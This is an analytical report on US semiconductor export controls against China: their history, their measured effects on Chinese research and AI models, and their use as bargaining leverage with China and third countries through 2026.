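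The Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in 1988 to build India's own supercomputer, and the centre presented its PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its engineers couldn't make a single very fast processor like Cray's, so they linked many slow ones. They used transputers, British-designed chips that India could import freely. With 256 of these, the PARAM had a theoretical peak of about a billion operations a second, roughly four times that of the Cray X-MP/14. In practice it performed perhaps 100 to 200 million, because the processors spent much of their time exchanging data.

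Within three years, India had a machine in the same class as the Cray it had been allowed to buy. But a weather program written for one fast processor can't run on hundreds of slow ones until someone divides up the work, and India's forecasters kept using their Cray well into the 1990s. India gained engineers who could build parallel computers, and it has built PARAM machines ever since, mostly with foreign processors.

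India could respond so quickly because the United States restricted whole computers but not the parts inside them. The present rules restrict chips and the tools for making them, so a country in India's position would find it much harder to build a substitute from imported parts.

### Tianhe-2 and the Sunway TaihuLight

In June 2013 China's Tianhe-2 became the fastest machine on the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. It contained 80,000 Intel chips and reached 33.9 petaflops, nearly twice the speed of the fastest American machine. The National University of Defense Technology built it, but an expert quoted in Science|Business' *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science* (2023) said researchers also used it for energy, biology, environmental science and drug discovery.

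Tianhe-2's operators planned to raise its theoretical peak to about 100 petaflops with newer Intel chips. The US government refused Intel an export licence and in 2015 put the university that built the machine, along with several computing centres, on the Entity List. The university then designed its own accelerator, and the upgraded machine entered the supercomputer ranking in June 2018 with the planned peak and a measured speed of 61.4 petaflops. The ban therefore seems to have delayed the upgrade by about three years, and the machine still needed its old Intel processors alongside the new accelerators.

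Meanwhile China had taken first place with a different machine, the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, which reached 93 petaflops in June 2016 using only Chinese-designed processors. Chinese officials must have started the project before the Intel ban, because TaihuLight appeared little more than a year after it and designing a processor takes several years. An earlier Sunway supercomputer had used Chinese processors in 2011. The dates therefore don't support the claim, often made by critics of export controls, that TaihuLight proves the ban backfired, though the ban may have made Chinese officials more willing to pay for later machines.

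TaihuLight was also weaker than its ranking suggests. Its memory was slow compared with its processors, which affects most simulations far more than it affects the equations used for the Top500. On a second test, which imitates how simulations fetch data, it reached 0.37 petaflops in 2016, or 0.3 per cent of its theoretical peak. Tianhe-2, with its older Intel chips, reached 0.58 petaflops. Programmers also had to rewrite their code for TaihuLight so that it explicitly managed the tiny memory beside each core.

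Some Chinese teams did this very well, winning the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing, in 2016 for a simulation of the atmosphere and in 2017 for one of an earthquake, both on TaihuLight. A team can do excellent science on a machine that is hard to use if it can spend a year tuning one program, but the machine is much less useful to a chemist who wants to run a standard software package right away.

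### Listed supercomputer makers and the Top500

Dohmen (2025) notes in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that in 2019 BIS listed Sugon, a supercomputer maker that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Hygon, a processor company that Sugon had helped to fund. Hygon's processors used a design licensed from AMD, which stopped supplying newer designs after the listing. Hygon kept selling and developing processors based on the design it already had, but no longer benefited from AMD's improvements.

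The 2021 listings covered four more computing centres and the makers of processors for the Tianhe and Sunway machines. By the end of that year China apparently had two computers capable of an exaflop, a thousand petaflops, some months before the first American one entered the Top500. Both used Chinese-designed processors, and work on them was too far along for the listings to stop it.

The owners of these computers never submitted them to the Top500, which relies on voluntary entries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that China stopped submitting any systems in 2022. Publicity had probably become dangerous, since American officials can learn from an entry who has a fast machine and whose chips are in it. Outsiders now learn about Chinese supercomputers mostly from research papers that describe calculations run on them, so the restrictions have made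 their own effects harder to measure.

China had kept up in conventional simulation after years of restrictions, but it was far behind in AI computing less than three years after the first chip rule. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China 15 per cent, though they estimate that their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Part of that gap is due to American companies' enormous spending rather than to the controls.

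### Why growth under controls proves little

China's scientific output has kept growing under the export controls. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) counts about 604,000 Chinese publications in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. The paper calls this a 54 per cent rise, but its figures imply 117 per cent. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) finds that China produced 1 per cent of the science behind its patents in 2000 and 26 per cent in 2025. China's share overtook the American share in 2021.

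Chinese science was already growing fast before the controls, so such figures don't show that the controls failed. Dohmen reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences more than doubled its number of highly cited papers between 2012 and 2022. The controls had an effect if output grew more slowly after 2022 than it would have otherwise, but nobody can observe how fast it would have grown if the United States had kept selling chips.

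People make very different assumptions about what would have happened without the controls. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, Chris Miller imagines that the Chinese foundry SMIC would have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. Compared with that scenario, China has lost a great deal. Someone who thinks Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia would instead compare today's China with one that had plenty of chips but a weaker chip industry. Both guesses are reasonable, and much of the disagreement about whether the controls worked comes from people making different guesses.

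Economists estimate what sanctioned organisations would have done without the controls by comparing them with similar ones that the controls didn't touch. Suppose a Chinese firm files 100 patents in the year before it goes on the Entity List and 110 two years later, while a similar firm that stays off the list goes from 100 to 122. The sanctioned firm files more patents than before, but about 10 per cent fewer than if it had kept pace with the other. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both firms' filings would have grown at the same rate without the sanctions. Researchers can check whether they grew at the same rate beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still unproven.

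### Sanctioned firms

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), used international patent records to compare Chinese firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same industries that had similar patenting histories. The two groups had followed similar trends before the listings. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14 per cent when weighted by citations.

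The whole decline came from firms whose inventors had earlier worked with Americans. Among firms without American partners, those that kept patenting filed about as many applications as before. Cao and colleagues also found that listed firms' inventors worked less with Americans and more with people in places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This suggests that firms suffered mainly because they lost American collaborators, though firms with American partners may also have used the most American equipment.

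Firms that already had many patents lost less. The sanctions also affected firms that weren't on the list. Chinese firms in fields that use technology from the sanctioned fields filed fewer patents, while firms in fields that supply the sanctioned ones filed slightly more, presumably because they had new customers. These effects complicate the method, because an unlisted firm whose business has changed is a poor benchmark.

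Other studies find that sanctions increased patenting. Chinese researchers who studied nearly 1,000 firms between 2010 and 2020 attributed a 57.6 per cent rise in patent applications and a 52.9 per cent rise in research spending to American sanctions, Chen reports in *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*. They also found that innovation had become more expensive and less efficient. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* studied publicly traded firms from 2017 to 2022 and found that being put on the Entity List increased both patents and research spending. Preliminary results in Liu, Ruan and Zheng's *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* also show more innovation at sanctioned firms, but less at their American suppliers.

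The evidence on spending is just as mixed. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* estimates that listing raised firms' research intensity by 16.58 per cent the following year but did little for their innovation. Hayakawa and Yang, in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, compared matched firms from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in sanctioned firms' research spending and a fall in their total assets.

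The studies probably conflict partly because of what they count. Chinese local governments have long rewarded firms for filing patents, so a firm under political pressure to innovate can file many applications of little value. Research intensity is usually research spending as a share of revenue, so it rises when sales fall even if research spending stays the same. A firm can also spend more because it has to reinvent something it used to buy. Cao and colleagues' result deserves somewhat more weight because they adjusted for quality and tested their comparison in several ways, but the sanctions they studied all date from before the 2022 chip rule. None of these studies measures how much computing power a firm lost. The Entity List cuts off software, parts and machine tools along with chips, and it deters partners who could legally help.

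### Universities and their American partners

The Seven Sons of National Defence, seven Chinese universities with close military ties, are all on the Entity List. In *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, Lu and Xiao (2025) collected about 254,000 papers from these universities. The universities' joint work with American institutions grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell, while their work with other Chinese institutions and with other foreign countries grew until 2023.

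Lu and Xiao link the fall to the listings, but they have no comparison group and say that they haven't estimated a causal effect. They also date the listing of the two Harbin universities to May 2019, a year too early, so the fall may have begun before the listing. Two of the other universities, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, had been on the list since 2001, yet collaboration with them evidently grew for years. Visa refusals, the pandemic and American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties probably contributed more to the fall than the list did.

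Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of one of these causes, the China Initiative of 2018, a Justice Department campaign against espionage that made joint research harder. They compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. Both groups lived under the same Chinese policies and the same pandemic, so the comparison is a good one. Yearly citations of the researchers who had worked with Americans fell by 6 per cent relative to the other group's. That figure measures the effect of losing colleagues and funding, with no change in anyone's computers. No equally careful figure exists for the loss of chips.

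### Research at the companies that sell chips

CSIS studied how export controls affected 30 American and allied semiconductor companies, all members of a stock-market index. It used what their managers had told investors to decide which companies the controls had affected, and compared research spending in the two years before and after each round of controls. The claim that the controls did no harm to innovation at these companies sometimes appears in arguments about China, although none of the companies are Chinese.

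After the 2019 sanctions on Huawei, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30 per cent. Patent filings rose by 21 per cent at the affected companies and 12 per cent at the others. After the October 2022 controls, affected companies raised spending by 68 per cent and the others by 27 per cent.

The controls are very unlikely to have caused that difference. The affected companies sold AI chips, or the means of making them, just as worldwide demand for AI surged, and CSIS itself offers this explanation. The study does address a common fear in 2022, that lost Chinese sales would deprive American research of money. That didn't happen in the first two years, though the companies might have spent even more with Chinese revenue. Research spending also doesn't show what the research produced, and it was too early to count patents filed after the 2022 rule.

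### What Chinese researchers say

Three months after the first chip rule, Science|Business asked several Chinese researchers how it had affected their work, but none replied. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies suggested that dependence on American technology was too sensitive to discuss in public.

Western experts were more willing to make predictions. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, thought that institutions had stockpiled enough Nvidia A100s to delay the damage, but that China's AI research could suffer within one to two years if the United States enforced the rules. Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out that a fixed limit becomes stricter as technology improves, because a growing share of new chips exceeds it. In February 2025, when Triolo's two years were up, Dohmen still expected the stockpiles to last a few more years. Legal sales of chips like the H800 and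 H20, along with smuggling and renting, had kept replenishing the supply, so the conditions for Triolo's prediction were never really met.

Few scientists have since spoken openly about lacking computing power. The clearest statements are small admissions in research papers. One Chinese Academy of Sciences group, for example, reported that it had too little computing time to finish training its larger materials models. People at AI companies say more. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but that the embargo on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American rivals could devote a great deal to research. Such a shortage hurts research first, because a company can postpone an experiment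 more easily than it can turn away customers.

The November 2026 limit on rented chips drew stronger reactions. The news agency AFP interviewed Chinese investors and developers for *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, published in The Straits Times. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, told AFP that the mood was worried but not yet depressed. He called the rule, together with American companies' efforts to stop Chinese companies from training on their models' answers, a "total lockdown" in the short term. His essay on the subject circulated widely before someone took it down, which supports Arcesati's point about sensitivity. Haishi Li, an economist in Hong Kong whom Pak interviewed for *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, expects the rule to slow innovation at Chinese AI companies and help Chinese chipmakers.

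Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, thinks the controls have little effect on firms that build products on existing models. He told AFP that few of them train their own models and that those that do don't need the best chips. Most university departments are in a similar position.

All of these people have reasons to slant what they say. An AI company that complains of scarcity may be explaining why it is behind, or asking Beijing for help, and one that boasts of its independence pleases the government. Their statements are most useful when they go against the speaker's interest. Liang, for example, gained nothing obvious by saying publicly what his company lacked.

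### DeepSeek and the lag behind American models

Chinese AI models offer another measure, since training them takes more computing power than almost any other research. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Llama 3.1, a large open model Meta released five months earlier, took around 31 million chip-hours on H100s.

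DeepSeek saved computing power in several ways. V3 uses about a twentieth of its weights for each word it processes, and much of its training ran in 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's engineers also rewrote the software that moves data between chips, because the H800's slower connections would otherwise have left the processors idle.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to innovate in ways that American engineers, who had plenty of computing power, did not. This is plausible for the work on connections, which solved a problem that the American rules had created. But American and French companies had already built models that use only a fraction of their weights at a time, and DeepSeek had inherited a habit of careful optimisation from High-Flyer, the investment fund behind it. In testimony to Congress, Allen saw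 some merit in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency shows the controls are failing, but rejected the claim that advanced AI no longer needs large numbers of the best chips. The $5.6 million figure excludes the experiments before the final run. DeepSeek's H800s were also legal when Nvidia sold them, so V3 is mostly evidence of the weakness of the 2022 rule, which BIS tightened a year later.

Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts. It treats Chinese companies' use of worse chips and foreign data centres as direct evidence that the controls have had their intended effect. Inferior chips are certainly a handicap. DeepSeek's researchers judged that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But either side can claim almost any outcome if success despite scarcity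 counts as proof that controls backfire and hardship counts as proof that they work. A fair test would require predicting in advance how far behind Chinese models should be.

The best Chinese models are now about six or seven months behind American ones, close to Epoch AI's average of about seven months since 2023. So the lag hasn't changed much, although American companies have far more computing power. Either computing power matters less than supporters of the controls believe, or Chinese companies have made up for the shortage by renting, smuggling and copying. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would double if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work, which suggests that copying is a large part of the explanation. A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability, because if American models start to improve twice as fast, seven months covers twice as much progress.

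Comparisons of test scores can mislead in the other direction. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that, as of early 2025, the gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. When two models approach full marks on a test, their scores converge even if one is much better at harder work. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper from April 2026, finds that gains on AI tests followed successive restrictions on Nvidia's chips. But AI models were improving everywhere in those years, so this sequence is little evidence of the restrictions' effect.

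### China's open AI models

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a change in how Chinese developers work by counting how often people copied AI projects on GitHub, where programmers share code. They studied the five weeks around four American policy events: the law that subsidised American chipmaking in August 2022, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For projects related to language models, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among developers in China and by 0.012 among those in the United States. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a move towards models that developers can run and change themselves, without a foreign company's permission.

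The difference is less reliable than it looks because they guessed each developer's country from the hour of day, assigning every copy made up to the 17th hour to China and every later one to the United States. If the hours are in universal time, as they are in GitHub's public records, "China" includes the European working day and much of the American morning. DeepSeek also released V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 rule, and that release would have set off a wave of copying regardless of US policy.

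Jin and colleagues also found more Chinese research on saving computing power after 2022, such as work on shrinking models and running them on phones, as one would expect if researchers were short of chips. But they compared numbers of papers, not shares. Chinese AI research was growing in general, so the number of papers on saving computing power would have risen even if researchers' priorities hadn't changed. They describe their results only as associations.

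Their data also show that American and Chinese scientists mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. Whatever drove Chinese companies to release their models, scientists in both countries can now use them, including scientists who could not have trained one themselves.

### Comparisons that would tell more

When controls cover some goods but not others, economists can test their effects better than they could with national totals. In 2007 American officials considered restricting 77 categories of goods for China, then dropped 18 after a review. Economists can compare Chinese firms that relied on the restricted goods with firms that relied on the 18 categories that were nearly restricted. The two groups aren't quite alike, because officials chose what to drop based partly on its military relevance and how much of it the United States exported, but they are much more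 alike than a sanctioned company and an ordinary one. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* reports that a study of controls between 2007 and 2019 on goods with both civilian and military uses found that Chinese manufacturers produced more high-quality innovations.

The same idea could work for chips and science. BIS listed the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology in 2022 and the University of Science and Technology of China in 2024. A researcher could compare, over time, the university's groups that depend on AI chips, such as those that train force models, with its groups that hardly use computers. Comparing both with similar groups at universities that BIS hasn't listed would account for changes that affected the whole field. If the chip-dependent groups fell behind only at the listed university, and only after the listing, the loss of American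 technology would be the most likely cause.

To attribute the result to computing power, the researcher would also need to know which chips each group used and for how long. AI papers often report this, but a Chinese group that trained its model on smuggled chips has good reason to leave out the hardware.

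## Chips as a bargaining instrument

Governments can also bargain with chip controls. Since 2025 American officials have repeatedly eased them during trade talks with China, mostly while China was withholding rare earths and other minerals. They have also used access to chips to influence countries in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

### How control of a supply becomes power

The 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes the general mechanism. Networks that carry money, data or goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what they do (the "panopticon effect"). One of the article's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose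 messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorists' payments. In 2012, after heavy American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

The United States can refuse export licences for AI chips, and it can learn who uses the chips it allows abroad, because the November 2026 rule makes sellers collect data centres' customer records. But chipmaking relies on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, so American power over chips depends partly on those countries' cooperation.

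Being able to cut a country off doesn't guarantee that it will give in. Let D be what the target would lose without the supply, and C the cost of the concession demanded. Let p be the chance that the supplier cuts it off if it refuses, and q the chance that the supplier cuts it off even if it agrees. Refusing costs the target pD on average, and agreeing costs C + qD, so it should agree only if

C < (p − q)D

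Suppose losing its chip supply would do the target country 100 units of harm, and it sees an 80 per cent chance of losing the supply if it refuses a demand and a 10 per cent chance if it agrees. It will then accept a concession that harms it by up to 70 units. If it finds substitutes that halve its loss, it will accept only 35. If it has no substitutes but sees a 60 per cent chance of losing the supply even after agreeing, it will accept only 20. So a threat works best when the target lacks substitutes, believes the threat, and trusts the supplier not to cut it off after it agrees.

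China lacks good substitutes for American chips, since Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Investors seem to agree, as the Hang Seng Tech Index of Chinese technology shares fell 13 per cent in the two weeks after the news about Megaspeed and the November rule, according to Mint. The Megaspeed scandal probably explains part of the fall. The threat to withhold chips is also believable, because the United States has been withholding them since 2022.

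American promises of restraint are much weaker. Nvidia designed the H20 to satisfy the rules, and the government restricted it anyway. President Trump can't bind Congress, where bills would ban sales he might want to offer. His party lost both chambers in November 2026. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises.

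China has its own chokepoint in minerals. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony. China also refines most rare earths, the metals in the strongest permanent magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Other countries know how to produce these materials but stopped because China produced them more cheaply, and new mines and refineries take years to build. China and the United States can therefore do each other serious harm in the short run, but each loses leverage as the other invests in replacements.

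### From the H20 ban to the truce

China first retaliated against chip controls by restricting mineral exports on a large scale in December 2024. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States just after the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths. The United States restricted exports of the H20 the same month.

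Magnets soon ran so short that Ford closed a Chicago car factory for about a week in May. Late that month the US government restricted exports of chip design software to China. The restriction served almost entirely as something to trade, and the government lifted it about six weeks later, in early July, as part of a deal to resume rare earth shipments.

The H20 reversal followed in mid-July. Howard Lutnick, then commerce secretary, said the government had included the chip in its deal over magnets. His account may be true, but officials also had reason to present a concession to Nvidia as a success in negotiations with China. Jensen Huang had met Trump a few days earlier to argue for the sales, and China had already agreed in June to speed up its licences for rare earths.

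In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. Trump wanted 25 per cent on the H200. Those chips must pass through the United States for testing, so the government avoids the legal problem by charging the 25 per cent as an import duty. On the $2.4 billion of H200 revenue that Nvidia reported from China in the three months to October 2026, the duty would come to about $600 million, roughly three times BIS's budget in 2024.

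Nvidia or its customers make these payments, and the Chinese government concedes nothing in return. The payments also give the US government a financial interest in approving sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. If a chip would help China's armed forces too much to be sold, a 25 per cent duty does not change that.

The Chinese government treated the American concession as worth little and discouraged its companies from buying the H20. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials then pressed companies to avoid it. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers addicted had angered senior officials. In terms of the formula, China accepted a shortage to reduce D, because a country that has learned to manage with Huawei's chips will concede less for Nvidia's. It may also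 have wanted Washington to believe that D was already small.

The most serious confrontation began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. The controls were modelled on the American foreign direct product rule and would have required a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China would have reviewed requests for rare earths to make advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

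Trump and President Xi Jinping settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended the October controls worldwide, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) explains. China also paused its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Each government mostly gained the withdrawal of a threat the other had made only weeks earlier. The pause in the gallium ban was a larger gain for the United States, but China kept its general licensing system and its ban on supplying American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

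In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China, and China made no public concession in return. China then blocked most imports of the chip, as it had with the H20.

### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The results included a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. BIS then extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date. China did the same with its suspended ban on supplying goods with military uses to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

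BIS published its rule on rented computing power in mid-November, three or four days before the two leaders were due to meet again in Shenzhen. Events in Washington suggest that the rule came from divisions in the administration, not from Trump wanting a new threat to bargain with. Press reports had just revealed that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS, according to Rhodium Group. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the rule themselves. Officials in Beijing also attributed the rule to these divisions, according to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If they were right, the rule did little to improve Trump's bargaining position, because the people who wanted it didn't want to trade it away.

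Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that went against the two countries' common understandings. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The dispute illustrates the problem of assurance. China had kept exporting minerals under the truce and still lost access to chips, so it has less reason to expect that its next concession will protect it.

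The meeting on 19 November was friendly but settled nothing about chips. The leaders promised an action plan for "strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI and drugs. CNA notes that AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the talks. In a television interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

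China did not retaliate immediately. On 24 November it extended the pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but only for two months. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), China is waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the rule, and Xi wants calm relations before a leadership congress in 2027. American policy was also hard to interpret. On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and the same day Trump helped Huang, who had resigned over the scandal, return as Nvidia's chief executive.

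By early December 2026 the two governments had these measures on hold, among others.

| Measure | Imposed by | What would happen if it returned | On hold until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | Companies at least half owned by listed organisations would face the same restrictions | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | Many foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese licence | 10 January 2027 |
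| Controls on 16 American organisations | China | They could no longer buy Chinese goods with military uses | About 10 January 2027 |
| Minerals ban of December 2024 | China | Gallium, germanium and antimony could not go to the United States | 27 January 2027 |

Both sides are adding trade measures they can bargain with before Trump and Xi meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Washington has announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. China will require export licences for certain legged robots and their parts from 29 December, and restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products should follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' guide that cites Reuters for the second point.

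### Trading security controls for concessions

The best argument for trading is that the United States needed what it got. American factories and weapons makers can't replace Chinese magnets quickly, and a government that refused on principle to discuss its controls would have had to endure the shortage or find something else to offer. The United States also gave up fairly little by suspending the affiliates rule. According to the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), BIS expected only 245 fewer licence applications over the year. The rule's full effect was larger, since many sellers would have dropped a customer rather than apply. But it added little to the restrictions on powerful chips, which already applied to every buyer in China.

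Timing is another argument for trading controls away. A ban on the H20 was worth more in negotiations in 2025 than it will be in 2028, when Huawei will probably offer a better chip. If a control will lose its value anyway, the government may as well trade it for a concession first.

Critics of trading away export controls argue that the security danger remains after the deal. BIS issued the affiliates rule because listed organisations could buy restricted goods through their subsidiaries. With the rule suspended, they still can, and China's supply of rare earths does not make those purchases less dangerous. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that BIS has given no substantive reason for the latest extension. Either the rule matters less to national security than BIS claimed, or the government has accepted a security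 risk for the sake of trade.

Accepting such a risk can be reasonable. Governments bargain over weapons they consider vital, so a willingness to trade chips doesn't show that chips are unimportant. But in an arms-control treaty, both sides usually give up similar weapons, which reduces the danger that led them to build those weapons. Trading chips for magnets reduces an economic danger but leaves the military danger unchanged.

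Trading away controls also makes it harder to hold the coalition together. American officials have asked the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking tools for the sake of common security. A Dutch minister will find it harder to justify ASML's lost revenue if Washington relaxes its own controls in return for Chinese purchases of soybeans, which were also part of the Busan deal. The deals reward retaliation too. China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in 2025, so China has good reason to create more controls, and those on robots suggest that it is doing so.

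The drawbacks of a trade depend on what the government gives up. It can reimpose a suspended rule, as BIS has arranged to do automatically with the affiliates rule, but it can't recall a chip. An H200 delivered to Shanghai will work for years whatever happens to the truce. If the government wants to trade computing power, rentals would be a better concession than sales, because an American cloud company can see who its customers are and cut them off within a day. Rhodium Group's transactional policy, in which Chinese companies rent through large American providers, has this advantage. But Chinese companies would know how easily they could lose access, so China would concede less for it.

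On balance, the record supports trading chip controls for concessions in some cases. The United States got a clear and roughly proportionate return for suspending the affiliates rule. The H200 decision brought a duty that Nvidia or its customers pay, but no visible concession from China. Both deals contradict the claim that the controls are never negotiable, and China's government has stopped believing that claim.

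### Leverage over third countries

Most countries are in a weaker position than China because they have neither chip industries of their own nor minerals to withhold. Huawei can't meet demand in its home market, so it isn't yet a serious alternative supplier for them.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have used this dependence as leverage worldwide. It aimed to give access to large clusters to countries and companies that accepted American security conditions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2025). The United States and 18 close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries and Macau would have got none of the controlled chips. Each of the other 120 or so countries would have had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s until 2027, shared by all its companies except those that qualified for special status. A government could have doubled its country's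 quota by signing an agreement with Washington.

The quotas gave those governments a reason to cooperate, but they also offended friendly countries. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were in the middle tier, and the European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU's single market. The Trump administration abandoned the tiers before they took effect and began negotiating with countries individually.

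The United Arab Emirates has gained the most from this approach. American officials raised concerns about the Chinese ties of G42, the country's leading AI company, and in 2023 G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the next year. This is probably the clearest success for chip leverage so far. G42 had no substitute for American chips, could see that the US government might refuse them, and got what it wanted once it complied. In May 2025 the Emirates also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those it builds at home. Since July 2026 BIS has reviewed applications to export chips to the Emirates with a presumption of approval, and Legal 500 reports that shipments need no licence if everyone who will use the chips is on a list of approved organisations.

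In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also threatens any country that tolerates evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. BIS can add more countries without writing a new rule.

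Import restrictions are an unusual threat for an export-control agency to make. They could hurt Malaysia far more than a shortage of chips would, because the United States is one of its largest export markets. Malaysia had already tightened its own rules in July 2025 by requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, but smuggling continued. A government that wants to comply may still be unable to inspect every warehouse, so the restrictions could punish it for smuggling it can't fully control.

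Even close partners face new obstacles. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers based in Israel can't obtain one of the two statuses that let foundries ship their advanced chips without a licence, so their supply is interrupted unless they already have the other. Companies also face pressure from China. According to Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* (2026), China issued a decree in April 2026 (Decree 835) that lets its authorities act against companies that help carry out foreign measures it considers improper, including export controls. A Malaysian data centre that expels a Chinese customer to satisfy Washington could therefore face penalties in China.

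### The licensing letter on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied the same power to AI models, telling Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person. As with its restriction of the H20, the department issued a directive to a single company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) links the decision to the models' skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical security flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

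The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as people abroad. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government departments in allied countries lost access without notice and had no claim under their contracts. The Commerce Department authorised release to certain trusted partners that month, and access has since widened.

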